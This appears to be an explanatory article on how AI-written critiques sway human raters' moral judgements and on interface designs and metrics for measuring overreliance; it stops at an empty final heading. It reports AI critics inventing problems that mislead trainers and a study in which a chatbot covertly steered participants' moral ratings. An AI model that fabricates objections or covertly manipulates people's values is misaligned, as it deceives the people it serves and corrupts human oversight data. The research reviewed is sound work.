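# Interface designs that reduce overreliance on AI critiques during moral rating

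## What moral rating with AI critiques is and how it goes wrong

In moral rating, people called raters score or label how right, wrong or acceptable something is, such as an action described in a sentence or two, or an AI system's answer to someone who wanted advice. Researchers and AI companies collect these ratings from large numbers of people and use them to train and test AI models. Because raters miss things, a company may also show them a critique, which is an AI-written text that points out faults or overlooked considerations. Raters may adopt the critique's view instead of judging it, and their ratings then reflect the AI's opinion rather than their own. Designers of rating screens can guard against this in several ways, but most experiments on these methods used factual or practical tasks, so how well they work for moral questions is partly a matter of inference.

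In an invented example, a user tells a chatbot that she has seen proof that her close friend's partner is having an affair, and asks whether she should tell the friend. The chatbot advises her to keep quiet, because the relationship is the couple's own business and people who bring such news often lose the friendship. A rater then scores the ethics of this answer from 1 (clearly wrong) to 9 (clearly right). Working alone, he gives it a 7 because the advice strikes him as tactful and cautious.

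### Where the rating goes

The 7 may end up as training data. Chatbots such as ChatGPT learn partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides into two steps. First, raters choose which of two answers to the same question they prefer, and developers fit a "reward model" to these choices. Scores on a 1-to-9 scale can also be used here, since two scores imply a preference. The reward model gives each answer a number, and the bigger the gap between two answers' numbers, the more likely a person is to prefer the answer with the higher one. Second, developers adjust the chatbot to make answers with high numbers more likely.

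If many raters like discretion as much as this one does, the reward model will learn that preference and apply it to the many answers that no rater reads. The chatbot will gradually start telling people to keep quiet more often.

Some researchers train models on moral judgements more directly. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) pooled 1.7 million crowdworkers' judgements of everyday situations from older datasets and used them to train a model called Delphi to answer moral questions. The paper used the judgements unchanged, so Delphi learned any bias in them too.

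Moral ratings also serve as the answer key in tests of AI models. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) describes one such test, ETHICS, as a set of more than 130,000 written scenarios covering justice, deontology, virtue ethics, utilitarianism and commonsense morality. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) presents a test built from 22,451 personal dilemmas on a Reddit forum where strangers tell the poster whether they behaved acceptably. The test keeps the full spread of judgements on each dilemma, so a model has to match people's disagreement as well as their majority view.

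Companies also consult such ratings when they write rules. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of several value-laden prompts. OpenAI compared the rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and adopted some changes where the two differed. In *CoVal*, which uses data from the same project, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) observe that people ranking answers like these are rarely just checking whether an answer is correct. They weigh neutrality against guidance, or empathy against directness. The affair answer is an example, because it contains no factual error and a low score would have to rest on something the answer didn't take into account.

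### Why developers gave raters a critic

If human raters overlook a certain kind of flaw, training rewards answers that have it, and a model can learn to produce work that looks good but is systematically wrong. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) proposed AI critiques as a remedy, because confirming a flaw that has been pointed out is easier than finding it.

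A team at OpenAI trained a language model to criticise summaries. Raters had to list every fault they could find in a summary and score it from 1 to 7. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight model-written critiques after duplicates were removed, each with a button that copied it into the rater's own list. Raters with help found about 50% more faults and gave the model's summaries an average score of 4.9, compared with 5.6 from raters who worked alone. They edited only 15.3% of the critiques they copied.

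A rater may lower a score after accepting a good critique of a bad summary or a bad critique of a good one, and the score alone doesn't show which happened. To address this, Saunders and colleagues had people write summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw and checked how often other raters found it. Raters found the flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. The share of raters' criticisms that the summary's own writer considered valid hardly changed (71% with critiques, 73% without). This is decent evidence that the critiques mostly helped. The test would be hard to repeat for the affair answer, because people disagree about whether advising silence is a flaw.

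*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI's next critic, CriticGPT. Contractors inserted bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, described each bug, and then ranked several critiques of the altered code. The team trained CriticGPT on those rankings. Contractors who used CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive critiques than contractors working alone, and invented fewer problems than CriticGPT did by itself. The team also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers, most of them unrelated to code, that a first rater had called flawless. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique in view, and in 24% of these cases found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who checked "flawless" answers without critiques rated them similarly poorly only 6% of the time.

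Part of that gap presumably comes from real faults that the first rater missed, and part may come from people giving way to a confident objection. The comparison can't separate the two, partly because the people with critiques looked only at answers that the critic had already flagged. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may remove some human biases but introduce new ones, and that a consistent new bias in the labels could make training worse. OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), says that trainers sometimes mislabel an answer after reading about a problem that the critic made up. It also says that OpenAI was starting to build critics of this kind into its labelling work.

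Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, concede that CriticGPT "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". Its successor reviews every proposed code change at OpenAI and, by October 2025, handled more than 100,000 outside changes a day. They tuned it to raise fewer false alarms, accepting that it would miss some bugs, and they still call overreliance a serious risk because a team may treat a clean review as a guarantee. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) removes the human rater and uses critiques from a weaker model directly to improve a stronger one. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, keep the human rater and call this practice "rater assistance". They consider critics' results so far mixed, because contractors with CriticGPT did better than contractors alone but not better than CriticGPT alone.

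Nearly all of this concerns code, summaries and facts. The closest thing to a critic used in moral rating is much cruder. *MM-SCALE* (2026) asked people to score the moral acceptability of actions on a 5-point scale, and asked them to reconfirm whenever a model's score differed from theirs by a point or more. That happened for 5,284 of 21,977 scenarios, and people changed their rating in 366 of those cases (6.9%). The count doesn't distinguish people who had noticed something from those who had simply backed down.

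### The plain interface

Now add a critique to the affair example. In the plainest interface everything sits on one screen: the user's question, the chatbot's answer, the critique and the 1-to-9 scale. The critique, also invented, reads:

> The answer considers the couple's privacy and the user's comfort but neglects the friend's interest in knowing. She may be making decisions about her home, her money and her health based on a false belief. Suggested rating: 3.

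The suggested 3 is the verdict, the part of an AI's output that states what the rating or answer should be, and the rest is reasons. The rater who would have given a 7 on his own gives a 5 after reading the screen.

Several things may have led him to that 5. He may have read the critique before forming his own view, so that 3 was the first number he saw, and people tend to stay near the first plausible figure they see (psychologists call this anchoring). The critique also focused his attention on the friend's interest in knowing, and he is probably not thinking about whether she once said she would rather not be told, or how the partner might react to exposure. Agreeing also takes less effort, because he would have to answer the objection to stay at 7.

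A critique would still be slanted without its verdict, because critics are designed to find fault and a rater who sees only complaints can work out which way the score is supposed to go. Saunders and colleagues made their model critique every answer, even a perfect one, and used a separate score to estimate whether the answer deserved a critique. McAleese and colleagues found that longer critiques catch more real bugs but also contain more invented ones.

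After he clicks, the database stores a 5. The 7 isn't recorded because he never entered it, and nothing in the file distinguishes this 5 from one that a rater reached alone.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how such a screen affects labels in a subjective but non-moral task. Their 410 annotators read quotes from community conversations and marked which themes applied, such as the reasons people gave for getting vaccinated. Without AI help, a majority of five annotators endorsed 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. When the suggestions were shown, that rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on the layout. One theme, "basing decisions on data", went from 4 occurrences in the 200 quotes to 19. Annotators didn't work faster with the suggestions, but they felt more confident.

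Two of their findings bear directly on moral labels. GPT-4's score (F1, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1) rose from .47 to .79 when the researchers graded it against labels that people had made with its help. The model hadn't improved, but people's labels had moved closer to its own. Annotators also agreed with each other more. All five agreed with a suggestion 38% of the time when the suggested labels were already highlighted, against 8% without help. Researchers often take agreement between raters as a sign of good data, but here it rose because everyone had seen the same suggestion. When a company averages over many raters, their individual errors partly cancel out, but a slant in a critique that they all read does not.

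Some raters defer to AI more than others. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that, in a labelling task with objective answers, annotators with a favourable view of AI left more of its mistakes uncorrected. Those with a less favourable view wrongly changed more correct labels but were more accurate overall.

### Overreliance and underreliance

Moving from 7 to 5 may be the right response to the critique, since the chatbot may really have overlooked the friend. Overreliance means following AI input when it is wrong or unsound and the rater would have done better without it. If the critique had also falsely claimed that the chatbot told the user to lie if her friend ever asked, a rater who lowered the score for that would be overrelying. Underreliance means ignoring AI input that is right or sound. A rater who skips every critique because the last three were nitpicks will miss the friend's interest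 in knowing as well.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish overreliance, which is a behaviour, from trust, which is a state of mind. A rater may distrust the AI and still follow it to save time. The paper also notes that overreliance is harder to detect and measure in ethical judgement, where there is no agreed answer, than in medicine or programming, where an outcome eventually shows who was right.

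### Persuasion and deference

Two raters can go from 7 to 5 for different reasons, one because the critique's argument persuades him and the other because he defers to the AI. The first reads about the friend's interest in knowing, asks himself whether it matters here, imagines her signing a mortgage with this partner, and concludes that the chatbot was too quick to recommend silence. The second supposes that the AI has thought about it more carefully than he has. If both learned that the critique came from a faulty program that attaches objections at random, the first would probably keep his 5, but the second would have no grounds left for his. The first could also raise the same consideration about the next item without a critique on the screen.

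People range from using AI as a tool to deferring to it almost totally, according to *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026). Philosophers disagree about how much people should defer to AI. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that a reliable AI's output should be one reason to weigh with others, not a replacement for a person's own reasons. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, surveys explanations of why it seems odd to believe a moral claim just because someone said so. One is that people should gain and use their own moral understanding. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can be a source of this understanding when it is cooperative and not mainly a matter of deference. By that standard, a rater could gain moral understanding from the critique's sentences about the friend but not from its "3". Other philosophers see little wrong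 with deferring to a good moral adviser.

For ratings, the trouble with deference doesn't wait on that dispute. A company that asks people for moral ratings wants to learn something from people, and if the rater passes the AI's 3 along at a discount, it has paid for a diluted copy of a number it already had. One could reply that the company wants the correct label, whoever supplies it, and that copying is an improvement if the AI is the better judge. But someone would have to establish that it is, and an obvious way to check is to compare the AI with unassisted human ratings, the very thing that deference spoils. (Those are an imperfect standard themselves. *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese test set, carries the caution that labels from several annotators don't necessarily show what is morally correct.)

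Deference and overreliance can also occur without each other. A rater who defers to a sound critique may still give a sensible score. If a clever but unsound argument persuades a rater, he has overrelied on the critique without deferring to it, and an interface that only discourages deference may do little to help him.

Five designs change the plain interface to make raters use more of their own judgement. A cognitive forcing function makes raters think for themselves before they can accept the critique, for instance by having them name the people the advice affects. A second design records one rating before the critique appears and another afterwards, so that both are saved, for example a 7 and then a 5. A critique on request stays hidden until the rater asks for it. A fourth design shows evidence and considerations, such as a friend's interest in knowing the truth, but no verdict or suggested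 rating. In a debate, one AI system argues that the advice being rated was right, another argues that it was wrong, and the rater decides.

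## How far AI advice moves moral ratings

The drop from 7 to 5 in the affair example is invented, but several experiments have measured how far AI input shifts moral judgements. Participants in these experiments judged actions in short scenarios rather than a chatbot's answer with a critique beside it. Across the experiments, the AI input was a verdict alone, a verdict with reasons, or an argument against a view the participant already held.

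### A verdict with and without reasons

In the footbridge dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a bridge into its path, killing the stranger. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, put this case to an online panel in May 2023. Participants first read an exchange in which someone asked ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some saw an answer in favour and others an answer against. About half saw only the recommendation, without ChatGPT's reasons. The researchers also told about half that the advice came from "a moral advisor" and removed every sign of ChatGPT. The analysis covers the 1,269 people who could say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was.

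| Advice | Approved of pushing when advised to push | Approved of pushing when advised not to |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with reasons | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without reasons | 77% | 23% |
| "Moral advisor", with reasons | 75% | 18% |
| "Moral advisor", without reasons | 78% | 19% |

Participants were randomly assigned the advice they read, so the gap between the columns measures the effect of the advice even if no one knows the right answer. When the advice was attributed to ChatGPT, the gap was 43 points with reasons and 54 without. Every group received advice, so the study doesn't show how much of the gap came from advice for pushing and how much from advice against it. Most people reject pushing when they get no advice, which suggests that the advice in favour caused most of the gap.

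These figures are probably high. Krügel and colleagues chose the footbridge dilemma because earlier work had found unusually strong effects on it, and people who paid no attention to the advice were presumably more likely to fail the memory questions and be excluded from the analysis.

Participants found ChatGPT's advice more plausible when it included reasons (3.95 against 3.29 on a scale from 0 to 6), but they didn't follow it any more often. Among those who followed the advice, people who thought it came from ChatGPT also found it more plausible than people who read the same words from a "moral advisor", even though they gave ChatGPT less moral authority. Krügel and colleagues conclude that people welcome any way out of a hard dilemma and find a justification afterwards. If so, people defer to the advice and only later believe it persuaded them. This explanation is an inference, because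 the researchers asked about plausibility only after people had judged.

Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, found that reasons did matter. Their 165 participants, working in Russian, rated 18 trolley-style dilemmas on a scale from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 5 (absolutely necessary). A control group answered alone. A second group answered after hearing the answer of what they believed was an AI system, and a third also heard it give a sentence or two of justification, such as an appeal to minimising harm. The "AI" was actually a researcher playing recordings of a robotic voice. A fourth group joined a video call with six actors who all gave the same scripted answer. On 12 of the 18 dilemmas, the scripted answers went against what people normally find acceptable.

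Venerina and colleagues measured conformity as the average distance between a participant's ratings and a set of "predicted" ratings, so lower scores mean more conformity. The group with human actors scored 1.12, the group that heard AI reasons scored 1.23, and the group that heard AI answers without reasons scored 1.56. The first two scores did not differ significantly, but the third differed clearly from both. On this measure, AI advice with reasons moved people about as much as a unanimous group of humans did.

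The paper describes the "predicted" ratings as coming from the control group, but its conclusion makes sense only if they were the scripted ratings. If they did come from the control group, a low score would mean that someone had stayed close to the answers of people under no influence, and the ranking would be reversed.

The human benchmark also overstates how much the actors changed participants' opinions. Participants answered aloud and then privately on a form. In the group with actors, 56% of the spoken answers differed from the private ones, compared with 2.6% when the AI gave reasons and 0.8% when it did not. Participants often went along with the actors aloud but kept their own opinion, whereas any effect the AI had also appeared in their private answers.

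### Why the two experiments disagree about reasons

The most likely explanation is repetition. Krügel and colleagues gave each person one piece of advice on one dilemma, so nobody could learn whether the source was good. Venerina and colleagues gave people a dozen answers that most would consider wrong. In interviews afterwards, people who had heard the answers without reasons attributed them to poor training, and one called the AI a "soulless machine". People who had heard reasons tended to describe it as well versed in ethics. Reasons may therefore add little to a single verdict but protect a source's reputation when its verdicts repeatedly seem odd. Raters work through long batches, so in this respect they are more like the participants in Venerina and colleagues' experiment.

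The footbridge results count against the possibility that reasons matter only when advice contradicts people's judgement, as most of the Russian scripts did. Advice to push a stranger off a bridge contradicts most people's judgement, yet it was at least as effective without reasons as with them.

The medium may also matter. A bare answer could seem cruder from a robotic voice than in a chat window. Readers can also skip an argument that listeners would have to hear. But skipping can't fully explain the difference, because reasons did raise the plausibility ratings in the text experiment. Neither team compared text with voice, so the effect of the medium remains untested.

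The two studies also scored responses differently. In the footbridge study, Krügel and colleagues counted which side people chose, while the other experiment used a five-point scale. Giving reasons made a difference of about a third of a point on that scale, and a shift of that size can easily happen without anyone changing sides. The footbridge study had roughly 150 people in each group, and reasoned advice from ChatGPT did slightly worse in both directions, so the study is unlikely to have missed a large benefit from reasons, though it could have missed a small one.

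The footbridge study provides the stronger evidence of the two because it had far more participants and a measure that is easy to interpret. It implies that a suggested "3" on a rating screen can shift people's ratings even without the text above it. Neither experiment showed people reasons without a verdict.

### An argument against the rater's own view

Raters often see critiques of judgements they were inclined to make. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, came closest to testing how such critiques affect ratings. They asked 56 younger adults (aged 19 to 28) and 74 older adults (aged 65 to 83) in Japan to rate two dilemmas from 1 (definitely inappropriate) to 6 (definitely appropriate). These were the footbridge dilemma and the switch dilemma, in which pulling a lever diverts the trolley from five people to one. Participants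 then watched a recording of ChatGPT typing arguments against their answer from five perspectives, read the arguments aloud and rated again.

About 32% of participants crossed to the other side of the scale on the switch dilemma and 37% on the footbridge dilemma. A move from 3 to 4 counts as crossing, so some of these reversals may have been slight. No comparison group rated twice without seeing an objection or read a human's objection, so the experiment can't show how much of the change was due to the argument or to the fact that it came from an AI. An experimenter also reminded participants of their first answer before showing the objection, which may have added some pressure to back down.

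Each participant received an argument against their first answer, whether they had approved or disapproved of the sacrifice. ChatGPT had supplied competent arguments for both sides, so a reversal is not evidence that the first answer was wrong.

People who had found a dilemma difficult were more likely to reverse their answer, and on the switch dilemma, people who were less confident in their first answer were also more likely to do so. Trust in AI and experience with chatbots made no measurable difference, although annotators' attitudes to AI did matter in the objective labelling task described earlier. If this holds for raters, a company can't solve the problem by hiring people who are sceptical of AI. It should also expect critiques to have the most influence on the items raters find hardest, which are often the ones on which it most wants people's views.

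Older adults reversed more often than younger ones (39% against 23% on the switch dilemma and 41% against 32% on the footbridge), though the overall difference fell just short of statistical significance. On the footbridge, older participants who reversed scored lower on most of the cognitive tests. Tamura and colleagues suggest that these participants used the argument to save mental effort.

### Shifts that last

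An AI critic's influence on a rater might end with one item or carry over to the next. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested this with everyday wrongs, such as a manager who promotes a relative despite her poor performance. Fifty-three people in Hong Kong rated eight scenarios from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral), chatting with a bot for five minutes after each rating. For four scenarios, the chatbot discussed the scenario and covertly tried to lower a rating above 5 or raise one below 5. For the other four, it made small talk. Participants rated the scenario again after each chat, and 47 of them did so once more about two weeks later.

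| What the chatbot did | First rating | After the chat | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Made small talk (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The first row has fewer people because many never gave a rating low enough for the chatbot to argue for a higher one. The shifts are smaller than the two-point shift in the affair example. The researchers had told the chatbot not to ask for a different rating, so choosing considerations from only one side was apparently enough to shift people's ratings.

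Participants' first ratings set the direction of the chatbot's advice, so part of this pattern would appear through regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually low or high ratings to be less extreme the second time. Teng and colleagues checked for this by looking at small-talk scenarios with similarly high or low first ratings. Those ratings didn't change over the five minutes, so the immediate shift looks real.

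The two-week result is shakier. By then, ratings had also fallen for the high-rated small-talk scenarios, while ratings for those the chatbot had argued about held steady. The difference the chatbot made was therefore shrinking, though Teng and colleagues take the result as evidence that the persuasion lasted. The small-talk rounds also can't show how much ratings would have moved after any five-minute discussion of the scenario, even one without an agenda. Participants' views on how much punishment the wrongdoer deserved changed little and inconsistently, so it isn't clear how deep the shift went.

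In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) offer stronger evidence of a lasting effect, because they randomly assigned 124 people to discuss 20 dilemmas with one of two chatbots they had built. One chatbot argued from moral rules and the other from consequences. Participants judged the same dilemmas alone a week before the discussion and again two weeks after it.

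Half of the dilemmas described a harm that was worthwhile because it would lead to a better outcome overall, and half described a similar harm that was not worthwhile. The researchers calculated two scores from the responses. The outcome score is the share of non-worthwhile harms a person rejects minus the share of worthwhile harms they reject. Someone who rejects 9 of the 10 non-worthwhile harms and 5 of the 10 worthwhile ones gets 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The rule score is the share of worthwhile harms the person rejects divided by one minus the outcome score, which here is 0.5 / 0.6, or about 0.83.

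The rule-based chatbot raised people's rule scores, and the outcome-based one raised their outcome scores. Immediately after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations on the rule score and 0.98 on the outcome score. Two weeks later, the differences had shrunk to 0.53 and 0.73 but were still sizeable. In a second experiment with 274 people, each chatbot moved its target score by about 0.7 standard deviations compared with a group that never talked to a chatbot.

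Participants saw the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their answers and repeated them. If the effect does carry over to new items, someone who has used an AI critic for months may still be influenced by it when no critique appears. A clean comparison with unassisted ratings would then need raters who haven't been working with the critic.

### Labels that converge on the AI's view

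When many raters see the same AI input, their ratings also move closer to one another. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment on community conversations, annotators endorsed about twice as many of GPT-4's suggestions once they could see them. Disclosing that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. Annotators failed about 12% of simple comprehension questions, and seeing suggestions did not significantly change this rate. They were still reading the quotes, so a company that relied on such questions to detect overreliance would have missed it.

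Those suggestions were bare labels, but a small case from scientific peer review gives some reason to think that a critique without a verdict may have a similar effect. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT critique, without scoring, a paper that a machine learning conference had rejected. The conference's reviewers had given the paper 3, 6, 6 and 8, where 5 is just below the bar for acceptance and 6 just above it. Four researchers who read ChatGPT's critique gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The average fell only from 5.75 to 5.25, but the disagreement almost disappeared.

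Wang and colleagues suggest that the critique's long list of strengths and weaknesses may have anchored everyone's scores near the borderline, but there are other possible explanations. They had picked this paper partly because its reviewers disagreed so much, so a fresh panel would probably have disagreed less even without the critique. Two of the four new scorers never opened the paper and had little to go on except the critique. The original reviewers had settled their scores after hearing the paper's authors respond. One paper and eight scores are too few to tell these explanations apart.

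Researchers who collect moral ratings often do so partly to record disagreement, as with the test built from Reddit dilemmas, whereas an editor has to reach a single decision and may welcome some agreement. If five raters who would have split three to two all read the same critique, the dataset may show a consensus that doesn't exist.

### Why a model's test score goes up

When labels serve as the answer key for testing a model, and the people who made them could see that model's suggestions, the model is partly marked against its own opinions. Schroeder and colleagues measured the effect with the F1 score, which combines two fractions. Precision is the share of the model's labels that the answer key confirms. Recall is the share of the answer key's labels that the model found. The formula is

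F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and the result is low if either fraction is low.

Suppose a model flags 30 of 100 pieces of moral advice as unacceptable. Raters who don't see the model's flags flag 21, including 12 that the model also flagged. Measured against these raters' flags, the model's precision is 12/30 (0.40), its recall is 12/21 (0.57) and its F1 is 0.47. A second group rates the same 100 answers with the model's flags on the screen and flags 26, including 22 that the model also flagged. Measured against this group's flags, the model's precision rises to 0.73, its recall to 0.85 and its F1 to 0.79, although its own flags haven't changed.

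The counts are made up, but the two scores match GPT-4's averages in the experiment. The team tested a second model, Llama, in the same way, and its score rose from .44 to .79. On one theme, health education and support, GPT-4's score rose from .20 to .76. Schroeder and colleagues think the model may have understood this theme differently from the annotators. If so, the annotators who saw its suggestions adopted its definition. A developer who saw only the higher scores might decide the model no longer needed human checking.

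The assisted labels might be better, but the score would rise in the same way whether the model had corrected people's mistakes or people had deferred to it.

Using the labels to test a different model may not avoid the problem either. Llama scored .62 when graded against GPT-4's labels, compared with .44 against those of unassisted annotators. The two models agreed with each other more than either agreed with people, so labels that lean towards one model may also inflate the other's score.

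None of these experiments measured this inflation on moral labels. But the arithmetic is the same for any kind of label, and the moral experiments above leave little doubt that people's answers can move towards an AI's. An answer key for testing a model's moral judgement should therefore come from people who haven't seen that model's ratings or critiques of the same items.

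## Measuring overreliance when there is no agreed right answer

AI input can move moral ratings, but a drop from 7 to 5 can be a sensible response to a sound critique or overreliance on a flawed one. Researchers who study reliance on AI usually tell the two apart with an answer key, which moral ratings rarely have.

### Measures that count answers

Suppose a rater labels 100 pieces of chatbot advice as acceptable or unacceptable, sees an AI's label for each, and may then change his own. Assume for now that an answer key lists the right labels. The rater and the AI initially agree on 60 pieces and disagree on 40. Of those 40, the AI is right about 25 and wrong about 15. The rater switches to the AI's label on 20 of the 25 it got right and 6 of the 15 it got wrong.

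The switch rate is the share of disagreements in which he goes over to the AI:

switch rate = switches to the AI's answer / initial disagreements = 26/40 = 65%

*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) also uses the agreement fraction, the share of all final answers that match the AI's. Here it is 86%, although the rater had already agreed with the AI on 60 of those pieces. Neither measure needs an answer key, so neither can show whether the rater was right to switch.

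Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, divide the disagreements according to whether the AI was right:

overreliance rate = switches to the AI's wrong answer / disagreements where the AI is wrong = 6/15 = 40%

underreliance rate = failures to switch to the AI's right answer / disagreements where the AI is right = 5/25 = 20%

In one study, some participants were doctors who diagnosed patients from written symptoms, with advice from a simulated AI. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when they trusted it highly and 8% when they trusted it less. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its right diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. The switch rate, or how often doctors changed their diagnosis to match the AI's, would have shown only that they switched more often when they trusted it more.

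Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of measures that count successes instead of errors:

relative AI reliance = times a person who was wrong adopts right advice / times a person was wrong and the advice was right = 20/25 = 80%

relative self-reliance = times a person who was right resists wrong advice / times a person was right and the advice was wrong = 9/15 = 60%

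With two possible labels, these two measures equal 100% minus the underreliance rate and 100% minus the overreliance rate. With three or more, a person and an AI can give different wrong answers. Srinivasan and Thomason's formula counts a switch from one wrong answer to another as overreliance, while Schemmer and colleagues leave such cases out.

Both papers record an answer before the advice appears, but not all studies take that first answer into account. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found that ten counted any final agreement with wrong advice as overreliance, even if the person had been wrong from the start. If the rater and the AI were both wrong on 10 of the 60 pieces where they initially agreed, that method gives an overreliance rate of 16/25, or 64%, instead of 40%. Figures from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

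Either measure in a pair can also mislead when read alone. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with AI advice that was wrong half the time. Without explanations, relative self-reliance was 72%, which the researchers took as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice. But participants switched 28% of the time when the advice was wrong and only 30% of the time when it was right, so they were mostly keeping their first answers whatever the AI advised. When the screen highlighted the words that had influenced the AI, people were a little more discerning, switching 39% of the time when the advice was right and 31% when it was wrong.

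### Weight of advice

A score can also move part of the way towards the AI's. Weight of advice measures how far:

weight of advice = (final rating − first rating) / (advised rating − first rating)

For the affair answer, this is (5 − 7) / (3 − 7) = 0.5. A rater who stays at 7 gets 0, and one who moves to 3 gets 1. Moving away from the advice to 8 gives −0.25, and overshooting to 1 gives 1.5. If the first rating was already 3, the denominator is zero and the measure is undefined. When the first rating is close to the advice, small changes in rating shift the measure a lot. For example, a rater who moves one point, from 4 to 3, counts as having fully adopted the advice.

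Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, discuss two common repairs. Many researchers change values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, which can hide strong reactions. A normalised version avoids such values altogether:

normalised weight = |final − first| / (|final − advised| + |final − first|)

This measure always lies between 0 and 1, but it loses the direction of the move. A rater who overshoots from 7 to 1 gets 6/(2 + 6) = 0.75, the same as if he had stopped at 4.

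Weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards advice, can be measured without a right answer, but someone still has to decide what a good value is. According to Rosbach and colleagues, people typically move about 30% of the way, and 50% would generally be rational if the advice is well intentioned and independent. The 50% benchmark makes sense when two people estimate the same quantity, such as the percentage of tumour cells in an image, because averaging cancels out some of their errors. If a rater and an AI disagree because they value privacy differently, there may be no common quantity for the average to estimate.

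Many critiques don't suggest a rating, so researchers can't calculate a rater's change as a fraction of the distance from the initial rating to the suggested one. They can instead record the change in points and count it as positive when it goes in the direction the critique argues for.

### Substitutes for an answer key

Researchers can measure how much critiques sway ratings, without an answer key or initial ratings, by randomly assigning raters to critiques that argue in opposite directions. Half the raters of the affair answer would read that the chatbot neglected the friend's interest in knowing. The rest would read that it deserves credit for keeping the user out of a situation she may have misunderstood. If the groups average 4.6 and 6.2, the direction of the critique shifted ratings by 1.6 points. Krügel and colleagues used the same method with advice for and against pushing the stranger.

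Some of the influence this gap measures is reasonable, though, because each critique may raise a real consideration, and a careful rater who sees only one should probably shift their rating a little toward it. The critiques must also be equally clear and persuasive, or the gap will partly reflect the quality of the writing. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, show how much work that takes. Only 18 of their 200 everyday dilemmas passed their checks for a clean conflict between two values. For each of these, they generated four replies that paired each decision with each value. People who hadn't seen the intended labels had to identify the decision and the value correctly at least 85% of the time. Readers who shared a reply's value also had to identify both about as accurately as readers who didn't.

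Researchers can also use a separate panel of unassisted raters as the standard. If the panel averages 6.4 on the affair answer and raters who see a critique average 5.1, the critique probably lowered their ratings. But developers introduced critics because unassisted people miss things, so a good critique should sometimes move raters away from the panel. The standard also depends on how researchers combine the panel's answers. When Schroeder and colleagues required four of five unassisted annotators to agree on a label instead of three, the share of GPT-4's suggestions that counted as correct fell from 40% to 24%. The panel's full spread of ratings is more informative than its majority, but researchers can't use it to tell which individual raters overrelied.

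The standard could instead be the same rater's rating on another day. Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate tumour cells without help and then, after a two-week break, with AI advice. For moral ratings, it may be more useful to reverse the order and ask for another rating two weeks after the critique, without showing it again. A rater who moved from 7 to 5 after reading the critique and later returns to 7 was probably deferring to the AI. One who stays at 5 may have accepted the argument, or may remember the earlier answer and want to be consistent. A misleading argument can also still persuade a rater two weeks later.

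Asking raters to reflect can itself change their moral judgements. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports on a study in which thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to moral rules but no more sensitive to consequences. If that is right, a rating given after reflection isn't a neutral measure of what the rater thought before. A comparison group that reflects without having seen a critique would help separate the effect of reflection from the effect of the critique.

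A questionnaire about a rater's values is an imperfect standard for measuring overreliance, because a critique that moves someone away from the option their values seem to favour hasn't necessarily misled them. Park and colleagues gave 121 people a 21-item values questionnaire and used it to work out which side of each dilemma their values favoured, but they caution that the same value can motivate different actions. When participants chose which of three AI advisors to consult, the most popular advisor (40% of choices) reasoned from their values but recommended the option those values supposedly opposed.

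Finally, researchers can use items on which nearly everyone agrees and treat the consensus as the correct answer. All the formulas above then apply. Few people would approve of a chatbot that advised the user to blackmail her friend's partner, so a rater who accepts a critique praising that advice has probably overrelied. Schroeder and colleagues similarly built their comprehension questions from labels that 13 or 14 of 15 annotators had agreed on. However, such items are easy, and Tamura and colleagues found that people were more likely to reverse their answer when they had found a dilemma difficult. A low overreliance rate on obvious cases therefore may not hold for the affair answer. A consensus within one group of raters may also reflect a prejudice they share.

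### Sound and flawed critiques

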